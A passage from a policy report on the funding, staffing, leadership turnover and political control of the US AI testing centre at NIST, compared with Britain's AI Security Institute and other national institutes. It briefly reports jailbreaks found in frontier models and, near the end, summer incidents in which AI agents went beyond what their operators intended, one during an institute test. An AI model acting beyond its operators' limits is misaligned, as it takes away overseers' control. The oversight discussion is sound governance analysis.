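The administration could find money without waiting for that law. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Neither source is secure enough to fund permanent posts, because the next NIST director or Commerce Secretary could spend the money on something else.

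### What the centre's tasks would cost

The Institute for Progress has produced the most detailed estimate of the centre's needs. It listed the tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the centre, asked members of leading evaluation organisations what the work would require, and compared their answers with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. A centre that could do every task would need about $84 million a year. A limited version would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the President requested for 2027.

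| Work | Yearly cost in the full version | What the limited version would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bring experts on frontier AI into government | $3.5 million | Joint work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA; hackathons |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Everything beyond basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | Most work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects; frequent, comprehensive testing |
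| Distribute findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | Adding AI to industry's standards for responding to incidents; protecting developers' secrets from theft |

These four items add up to $52 million. The other $32 million would pay for leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

The think tank wants the centre to grow and signed the April letter asking Congress for more money, so readers have reason to check its assumptions. It is probably too optimistic in expecting the centre's tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work. The strongest American models already come close to completing "The Last Ones", and a test that the best models nearly pass can no longer measure how much they improve, so someone has to build a harder one.

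The estimate also leaves out duties that Congress might add. If the SAFE AI Act placed ten government evaluators in each of five companies, their full cost would be about $17.5 million a year, at the think tank's figure of $350,000 per person. That would use most of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill, leaving little for the centre's work on standards.

It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave the centre the same share of the national budget as Britain gives UK AISI. This figure is less useful because testing a model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one, so how much the centre needs depends little on the size of the federal budget.

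### How many people the money would pay for

The $350,000 figure starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington in 2025. The think tank multiplied this by 1.8, a ratio from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, offices and administration. It used the same figure for everyone, which overstates the cost of support staff and understates the cost of senior researchers.

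Computing is the other large expense. The think tank sets it at 8% of spending on staff and overheads, or nearly $6 million for the full $84 million centre. A smaller centre that tested the same models just as thoroughly would pay about the same amount for computing.

| Yearly budget | People before computing | People after $6 million for computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28 | 11 |
| $20 million | 57 | 40 |
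| $100 million | 285 | 268 |

Doubling the budget from $10 million to $20 million would therefore almost quadruple the staff. In practice, a centre with $10 million would buy less computing to keep more people, but it would then run fewer attempts on each model and get less certain results. The totals include support staff. At the think tank's ratio of one support post for every six to ten technical posts, a staff of 40 would include about 35 specialists to cover biology, cyberattacks, safeguards, foreign models and standards.

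By the same arithmetic, an advisory office for Congress seems affordable. The $6 million that supporters most recently requested for a revived Office of Technology Assessment would pay for 17 people at this rate, and the office would not need a computing budget for testing.

### What Britain spends

UK AISI says its budget is £66 million a year. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, slightly more than the Institute for Progress recommends for the US centre. The newspaper put the UK government's total backing at £360 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, the new money would come to about five times the US centre's appropriation each year.

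Press accounts of the funding gap between the two institutes differ mostly because they use different figures for the American budget. Transformer wrote in July that the British institute had almost six times as much money, counting $15 million for the US centre, including the loan. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million appropriation. Dividing the British institute's $88 million by these figures gives 5.9 and 8.8. The $10 million figure is the better guide now that the loan's two years have ended.

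Head counts are harder to establish. The New York Times reported that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees. The institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff. Transformer wrote that the British institute had more than three times as many people as the American one. The US centre probably has a few dozen, since $15 million would pay for at most 42 people at the think tank's rate.

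UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing on Britain's public research machines. It shares these machines with other users and cannot spend their value on anything else, but the access saves it from paying for all its computing out of the £66 million.

### British pay rules

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff outside the framework that normally governs civil service salaries for digital jobs. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, lists five salary levels, from £65,000–£75,000 up to £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance nearly doubles the salary. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, to the employee's pension.

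These salaries are high for public research in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, advertised a security researcher post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Even UK AISI's lowest technical level pays at least a quarter more.

These salaries are not high by American standards. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal grade that the Institute for Progress used for its estimate. The US centre could match Britain's pay for most specialists without a special exemption, although the same salary would be less competitive with what technology companies in San Francisco offer. The centre mainly lacks the money to fund enough posts.

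Neither government can match what the companies pay. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times. The institute attracts them with early access to unreleased models, contact with ministers and the freedom to publish some of their research. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break AI models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. These benefits appeal most to people who are early in their careers or already have money, and may appeal less to someone in mid-career with children and a mortgage.

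Public institutes now compete for staff with non-profits as well as AI companies. In June 2026 researchers from UK AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, helped launch a non-profit called Sequent. In August the organisation, by then called Resolution, announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant equals 16 years of the US centre's appropriation at the current rate, and it took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises salaries well above what non-profits and universities normally pay, though without the shares that AI companies offer.

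### Turnover at the top

The US centre has had three heads since April 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre for three months and resigned in July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since been acting head alongside his main job, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

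The damage probably extends beyond the director's office. A specialist who leaves a developer may give up shares as well as a salary, and may not be able to return. Possible recruits could see from Burns's dismissal that they might give all this up and lose the new job within a week. An acting director who also runs a whole agency has less time to persuade people to join, or to defend their work from officials who dislike it.

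In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The centre has only a few dozen staff, so it will lose a noticeable part of its leadership if they stop doing their old jobs. If they keep those jobs but report to someone else, the centre will still have their expertise, and the problem will be who controls their work.

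UK AISI has lost leaders too. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser who helped set up the institute, would succeed him. Irving left for family reasons and to found a research non-profit in California. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September, citing personal circumstances.

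Britain handled these departures better. The government named a new director as the old one left. Irving continues to advise the institute, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that Leung kept a part-time role. An institute that relies on tours of duty needs successors ready and a way to keep using the knowledge of leaders who leave.

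### Ways to recruit, and the conflicts they create

The most direct remedy is special hiring authority. Federal rules already let NIST pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary maximum, and exempt certain posts from the usual competitive hiring process. Obernolte's bill would limit the centre to 15 specially recruited experts, about a quarter of the staff its $20 million could support. A higher limit would help recruitment, but an administration can more easily fill posts with its allies when there is no open competition. Publishing the technical qualifications for each post would let a committee notice if that happened.

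Recruits from industry bring financial interests with them. The New York Times reported that Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to possibly $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth $100,000 in early 2023 would be worth more than $20 million, ignoring dilution, and few people could afford to give up a gain of that size.

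Federal ethics law bars employees from taking part in decisions that would affect their own finances. An engineer who keeps shares in one of the five developers with testing agreements must therefore stay out of work on that company, and perhaps on its competitors. In a team of 35 specialists, a few such exclusions could leave nobody suitable to test a particular model. The government could let recruits defer tax on shares they have to sell, as it already does for some officials, but they would still miss any later rise in value.

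Secondments let an institute bring in staff without hiring them permanently. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, state and local governments and some non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies. Federal agencies can also lend staff to each other without charge. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements useful in the short term but too piecemeal to support even the limited version of the centre. Borrowed staff also have divided loyalties. A professor may return to a laboratory that an AI company funds, and a security official may hesitate to criticise their home agency's tests.

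A new non-profit NIST Foundation could provide fellowships. The EPIC Act, a bill now before Congress for the second time, would create it. Companies and philanthropies could give the foundation money for training schemes and partnerships that NIST cannot easily run itself. But if a developer's donation paid the fellows who tested its models, the developer would have influence over the centre without employing anyone there. The statute could forbid donations from companies whose models the centre tests, or at least keep donors from choosing fellows and projects. Philanthropies would need similar limits, since some fund campaigns on AI policy.

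Contracts with national laboratories and universities give a centre access to specialists it could not employ full-time, such as a leading anthrax expert, whom few institutes can keep busy all year. The Institute for Progress budgets for contracts worth 10% of the centre's spending on staff and overheads, or about $7 million in the full version. The centre would still need its own experts to write the specification and recognise poor work. Contractors may also work for developers, so the contract should require them to disclose this.

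Britain already accepts company money for public research. UK AISI created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a gift of $7.5 million to it. OpenAI isn't paying the people who test its models, because the money goes to outside researchers and a separate charity helps to administer it. But the institute now has a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose safeguards it tries to break. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate British body, could depend on companies even more. The government is investing £100 million in it, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

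A committee could ask an institute for a yearly list of its staff's previous employers, the companies staff are barred from working on, and every gift or credit from a developer. The list would take little time to prepare, and members could question it without technical knowledge.

### Evidence that an institute can keep its staff

UK AISI's growth shows that a government can recruit specialists on salaries far below what companies pay, but not how long they stay. An institute can grow quickly while its most experienced people leave. An institute with 100 specialists has to replace 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, but only 25 if they stay for four. With longer stays, new arrivals also have colleagues who remember why earlier tests failed.

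The best evidence would be retention figures by role, showing how many engineers, biologists and cyber specialists remain after two and four years and where the others go. Departures to developers would raise a different concern from departures to universities. Committees should also ask how many candidates accept an offer, how long vacancies last, and how long new employees wait for a clearance. Obernolte's bill already requires a yearly report on the centre's staffing gaps, so Congress could add these figures to that report.

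An institute's output matters as well as its staff retention, because a stable staff may still be stagnant. An institute should be able to test each major model early enough for its findings to affect the decision to release it. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Transformer found that, in their reports on several 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with discovering vulnerabilities but did not credit the US centre with any. This is only weak evidence of a difference in ability, because companies choose what to include in those reports and the US centre may have shared its findings privately with them or with other agencies.

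The US centre has attracted a few very good people on a small budget. Its head of AI safety as of July was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, and Transformer reported that many observers rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. But the staff is so small that one resignation can end a whole line of work.

Losing part of its alignment team will also test whether UK AISI can keep its expertise when staff leave. Strong alignment research from the institute in 2028, done by different people, would be good evidence that it can. If the institute stops publishing on alignment, the government will have paid to train researchers for other employers.

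## Who controls the institute and whether lawmakers see its findings

Even a well-funded testing centre with excellent staff is of little use to Congress if the officials above it can withhold its results. The director of the centre at NIST answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President, and Congress oversees all of them.

Congress relies on findings from other agencies with a similar chain of command. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Labor Department, but members of both parties cite its jobs figures against the sitting president. They can do so because the bureau announces its publication dates in advance, publishes whether or not the figures are welcome, and uses methods that outsiders can check. President Trump dismissed its commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and the next report still came out on schedule.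 No law sets a publication schedule for the testing centre, so what it published in 2026 depended on what officials would allow.

### April and May: a removal and a deleted web page

The White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he became director. The removal is well documented, but the motive is less certain. Transformer reported that hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, was part of the reason, while Khanna wrote only that "many believe" this. The suspicion is plausible because, as Gizmodo recounts, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns would also have had an obvious conflict of interest over tests of Anthropic's models, though the government could have kept him out of those tests.

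At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official who spoke to the news website The Information. Reuters relayed the claim in October. If the claim is right, White House control began in the spring with Lutnick's consent, before the June order gave a formal reason for it.

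In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing models as before, so the deletion probably did not end the agreements. But the detailed terms were already secret, and the page was one of the few official texts a committee could quote to a witness.

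### The June halt

On 9 June, a week after Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary, and said the centre would continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

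Later letters from Congress rest on the same reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. A footnote in the letter from Senator Budd's office cites the Journal, and Khanna cites the Journal and Transformer.

The centre's later publications show that the halt was either short or partial. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain followed in July. NIST also lists an item on the August model GLM-5.3, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the November draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press nevertheless wrote on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

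That statement is too broad, but there is a gap. The work that continued to appear deals with Chinese models or with methods. The Kimi K3 assessment includes scores for the strongest American models as a comparison, but a member of Congress can't learn from it what the centre found when a particular American company submitted an unreleased model. Reports on such submissions were rare even before June, since those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024.

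The reports on Chinese models have apparently become narrower too. The White House's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether those models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that the centre's latest evaluations omitted this subject. Because "as appropriate" allows the omission, Congress would need firmer wording to guarantee publication.

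### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Three days after the Journal's story, the administration restricted access to two of the most capable American models. One of them, Fable 5, was the version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public with extra safeguards. Five Democratic senators described this sequence of events in a letter dated 3 August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office.

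- 12 June: the Commerce Department used a seldom-used export control power to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone in the world.
- 26 June: after private negotiations, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, after talks with the administration, OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-5.6, its latest model.
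- 30 June: the department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models.

In the PBS interview *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins called the move against Anthropic unprecedented. The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. According to the senators, later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards in limited circumstances.

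The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on these decisions. According to Transformer, the centre's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the decision resulted from a contest among people with access to the President, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Transformer also describes the centre's role in delaying and approving GPT-5.6 as peripheral, but gives less detail.

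This account relies heavily on unnamed sources and on earlier reporting by Politico, and outsiders cannot know how seriously officials took the briefings. The senators' letter does not identify who found the jailbreak. If the centre found it, the centre had more influence on the start of the episode than Transformer suggests.

It is also reasonable for elected leaders and their appointees to decide, and for testers to supply the facts. But Congress has no public record of those facts. In 2024, testers got round the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with publicly known methods, and nobody withdrew the model. A jailbreak matters more in a model that can attack computer networks, so the decision on Fable 5 may have been right. To judge that decision, members would need the centre's assessment of what Fable 5 could do once someone had broken its safeguards, and would need to know whether the Secretary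 had read it.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, the day the last controls ended. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. Budd argued that published findings help private researchers build better tests, and that the centre's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure models. He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". That wording left the decision with the White House, which could satisfy much of his request by publishing findings only on Chinese models.

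In August, the five senators also asked which agencies judge a model's risk, what part the centre plays, whether independent experts can help with the benchmarking, and how a company can contest a restriction. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw and from a capability too dangerous to release. According to Senator Schiff's office, they argued that the executive must keep Congress informed about how it uses its power over exports, because Congress delegated that power. They also worried about competition, since customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one.

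Ten days later Khanna wrote to Lutnick, asking him to justify the leadership changes, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. One question cited reports that the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall, but elsewhere in the letter Khanna wrote that Fall resigned in July. The department could use this inconsistency to dispute the part about Fall and say little about Burns.

In October two more Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the White House's still-unreleased testing framework under the June order (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to give the centre enough money and expertise. They also wanted the centre and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified outside testers adding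 to that work. They addressed their letter to Kratsios and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, but not to Lutnick, whose department houses the centre (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

An official can ignore a letter, and most of these came from members of the minority party. Democrats will control the next Congress, so some of the members who wrote in 2026 will be able to back their questions with subpoenas in 2027.

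### The Super Intelligence Force

Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton because President Trump had just put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a small group of senior officials that coordinates the government's work on AI. Its members include Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) described a team of four.

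President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social in early October. He said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* reported that it would also coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

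The force coordinates policy and the centre tests models, so in principle the force could act on the centre's evidence. The force has already told developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. But the chain of command is hard to follow. Lutnick's department employs the centre's staff, Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly help to manage them, and Clayton coordinates policy across the government. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, while the intelligence committees oversee Clayton's office, so officials could tell each committee that someone else is responsible for the decision it is asking about.

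### The move towards the White House

The Information reported on 12 October, citing a White House official, that the three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

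Nobody has confirmed either report on the record. The two reports support each other to some extent, because serving officials described the first arrangement and former officials described the second. The general direction therefore seems well supported, but it is unclear whether the three officials have new jobs or only new superiors.

Congress can ask for the text of a formal reorganisation, but an informal arrangement may leave no document to request. Moving the work closer to the President could also strengthen a claim of executive privilege, the President's right to withhold some communications from Congress. The privilege protects advice to the President and his close advisers much more strongly than it protects a test report by a NIST engineer.

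Reporting lines matter more under the SAFE AI Act's draft of 2 December, which would let the centre limit how quickly a company's models improve. Whoever directs the centre's staff could then influence which companies may compete at the frontier.

### The case for secrecy and central control

The administration has serious reasons for wanting some secrecy. Criminals could copy the methods in a detailed report on how testers broke a model's safeguards, and a ranking of models by their ability to attack networks would help a foreign government choose which weights to steal. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) quotes the June order's reference to "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". These reasons justify withholding methods and some scores, but they don't explain why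 a committee should not learn that a test took place, or why the centre could publish nothing about American models when UK AISI had published results on Mythos Preview within six days.

Speed is another reason. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions. The June episode supports the official's view. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who took part in the early discussions of Mythos, and the centre's director was not among them. A tester who took part in such discussions could correct a mistake about a model's abilities before anyone acted on it.

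Closeness to the President might also bring the centre prominence and money. The Associated Press mentions this argument without naming anyone who makes it. There is some support for it in Britain, where Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer. But the White House can only request a bigger budget, which Congress has to provide, and members who can't see the centre's findings have less reason to increase its funding.

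Critics answer that an institute under political control may alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that agency cuts, contradictory views on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's oversight. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's findings. Concern about industry influence is better founded, because business leaders reportedly had more say than the testers over the restrictions on Mythos and Fable.

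The timing also weakens the claim that White House control brings influence. If Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to manage the centre in April, it already had two advocates at the White House when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, and its tests still had little influence. The administration could reply that this is why the staff themselves need to move. That may be true, but the move would need to come with a guarantee that Congress still sees the results.

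### What each remedy would have changed

Congress could give the centre some protection by statute. The main proposals would have dealt with different events of 2026.

| Remedy | What it would have prevented or offset | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report to named committees | The effect of the June halt on Congress; the loss of the public list of agreements | The removal of Burns; the new reporting lines |
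| Classified annex | The secrecy about the grounds for restricting Mythos and Fable | The removal; the deleted page; the new reporting lines |
| Fixed term, with dismissal only for cause | The removal of Burns | The halt; the deleted page; the decisions on the models |
| Separate agency | Possibly the deleted page and the Commerce Secretary's invitation to the White House | The halt, if the White House ordered it; the removal |
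| Outside audit | Part of the gap in published results | The events themselves, which auditors could only document afterwards |

A reporting duty would help Congress most if particular events triggered it. The bills to codify the centre call for a yearly report, which might not have revealed a halt in June until the following year. A statute could instead require the director to send the House Science and Senate Commerce committees each completed assessment within 15 days, along with any new agreement and any instruction to withhold a result. The Justice Department has long argued that a president may review what officials tell Congress, so an administration might still delay a report, but every member could see that the deadline had passed. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, already have a similar channel. When one reports a flagrant problem to the agency head,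 the head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments.

Classified annexes would deal with the best argument for secrecy. In June, a few members could have read in an annex how the jailbreak worked and whether it justified disabling a product worldwide. They would need staff with security clearances to help them understand the annex, and they could not repeat its contents in public debate. Officials would also be tempted to put everything awkward in the annex. A rule would limit this if it required each annex to come with an unclassified summary stating at least which model the centre tested and what it concluded.

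Fixed terms and notice requirements offer limited protection. In 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner of labour statistics partway through a four-year term. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without it. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

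A statute could go further and let the director be dismissed only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress may not give this protection to the single head of a powerful regulator, but it left room for protecting lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and no role in making policy. The director of a voluntary testing centre might qualify. The director of a centre with the powers in the SAFE draft probably would not, so Congress may have to choose between giving the centre authority and protecting its head. Even a protected director could not have kept the agreements on the Commerce Department's website, but a director who could not be fired for objecting would have been in a better position to challenge the June halt.

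Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may find safety warnings inconvenient. Energy has its own national security experts and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency would control its own website and staff, and a Commerce Secretary could not invite others to manage it. Its head might also have joined the June discussions as an equal. But a national cyber director speaking for the President can instruct any of those departments, so moving the centre would protect it more from the Commerce Department than from the White House.

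Outside auditors could examine either the centre or the models. GAO could ask the centre for its unpublished assessments and establish who ordered the halt, but its report would arrive months later. Independent tests of the models would give Congress a second set of findings whenever the government's own testers stopped publishing. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition asked the Senate to make such evaluations "substantive, transparent, and independent", because neither the public nor lawmakers know much about what unreleased models can do. UK AISI partly filled this role in 2026, since members of Congress could read its results on American models, but Congress cannot require a foreign government to keep publishing them.

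None of these remedies would have made officials give the centre's tests more weight in June. A statute could require the Commerce Secretary to get a written technical finding from the centre before restricting a model, or within a few days in an emergency, and to send the finding to the committees with the order. The Secretary could still overrule the testers but would have to explain why in writing.

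## How institutes in other countries answer to their parliaments

A British minister who wants a law on AI has civil servants to draft it and usually has the votes in Parliament to pass it. An institute that convinces the minister is therefore close to changing the law. The US centre at NIST could convince the Commerce Secretary and still have to wait for Congress to act. Japan, Canada and Singapore work much as Britain does, and in the European Union normally only the Commission can propose a law. South Korea's system is the most similar to that of the United States, with a president and a separately elected legislature, although its executive can also introduce bills.

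An institute's influence abroad is thus weak evidence that the same design would work in Washington. Comparing countries is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether having a legal basis helps an institute get access to models. Even on those questions the evidence is limited, because the oldest of these institutes dates from 2023 and most frontier developers are based outside the institutes' countries.

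| | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Right of access to models | What it publishes | Duty to report to parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | The government | None | Selected evaluations and research | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, which lets the science minister run an institute | Its host, a state research institute | None of its own; the minister can demand information | Research and guidance on evaluation | None of its own; the National Assembly can inspect its host |
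| European Union | Commission decision and the AI Act | The Commission | Yes, including source code | A list of models with systemic risk; guidance | The Commission must report on the office by August 2028 |
| Japan | No statute; part of a state technology agency | Its host agency | None | Guides to testing AI systems | None |
| Singapore | No statute; based at a university | Its host university | None | Research and reports on joint tests | None |
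| Canada | No statute; part of the industry ministry | The ministry | None | Research that it funds | None of its own; the ministry reports on its plans and results |

### Britain's institute has no statute

No act of Parliament created UK AISI, so a prime minister can move it between departments without a vote. Andy Burnham did so on 22 July 2026. He broke up the science and technology ministry that had housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

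The move brought UK AISI closer to power but made it harder to scrutinise. House of Commons select committees mostly oversee one department each, and the committee that has questioned the institute most closely in 2026 oversees the business and science department, which the institute is not part of. The committee can still question Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, because he holds posts in both departments. The institute's staff are civil servants, who under long-standing government rules give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, so a committee is unlikely to hear the institute's own opinion of government policy in public.

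The government once planned to change the institute's status. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Ministers later told a Commons committee that they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would also have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding.

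Ministers never introduced that bill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to supervise most AI where people use it (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A 2026 act on crime and policing lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that ministers had not used the power.

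### What select committees have asked for and received

MPs noticed the weakness of voluntary access early. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and it asked the next government to name them, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Naming the developers would have cost the government nothing and required no new law.

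Committees have sometimes struggled to get a meeting with the institute. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked for one as part of its inquiry into AI and work. The institute did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote to the institute's director: "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). He had no statutory deadline to cite, but his letter was public, and on 13 October the institute gave evidence alongside senior officials. The committee arranged the session well, hearing first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then putting their concerns to four companies, and then questioning the government's side (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House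 of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

Parliament has also received unfavourable information without having to press for it. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told both Houses in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One happened during a test by the institute, whose staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. After detecting the problem, the institute stopped all related work, investigated and published the results, and it is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Narayan said that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented all of the incidents. This is reassuring about the technology, but it also suggests that the institute, which advises others on safety, did not adequately follow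 those practices in its own test.

Members of both Houses have since pressed for legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from each House, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In the Lords, a peer pointed out that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

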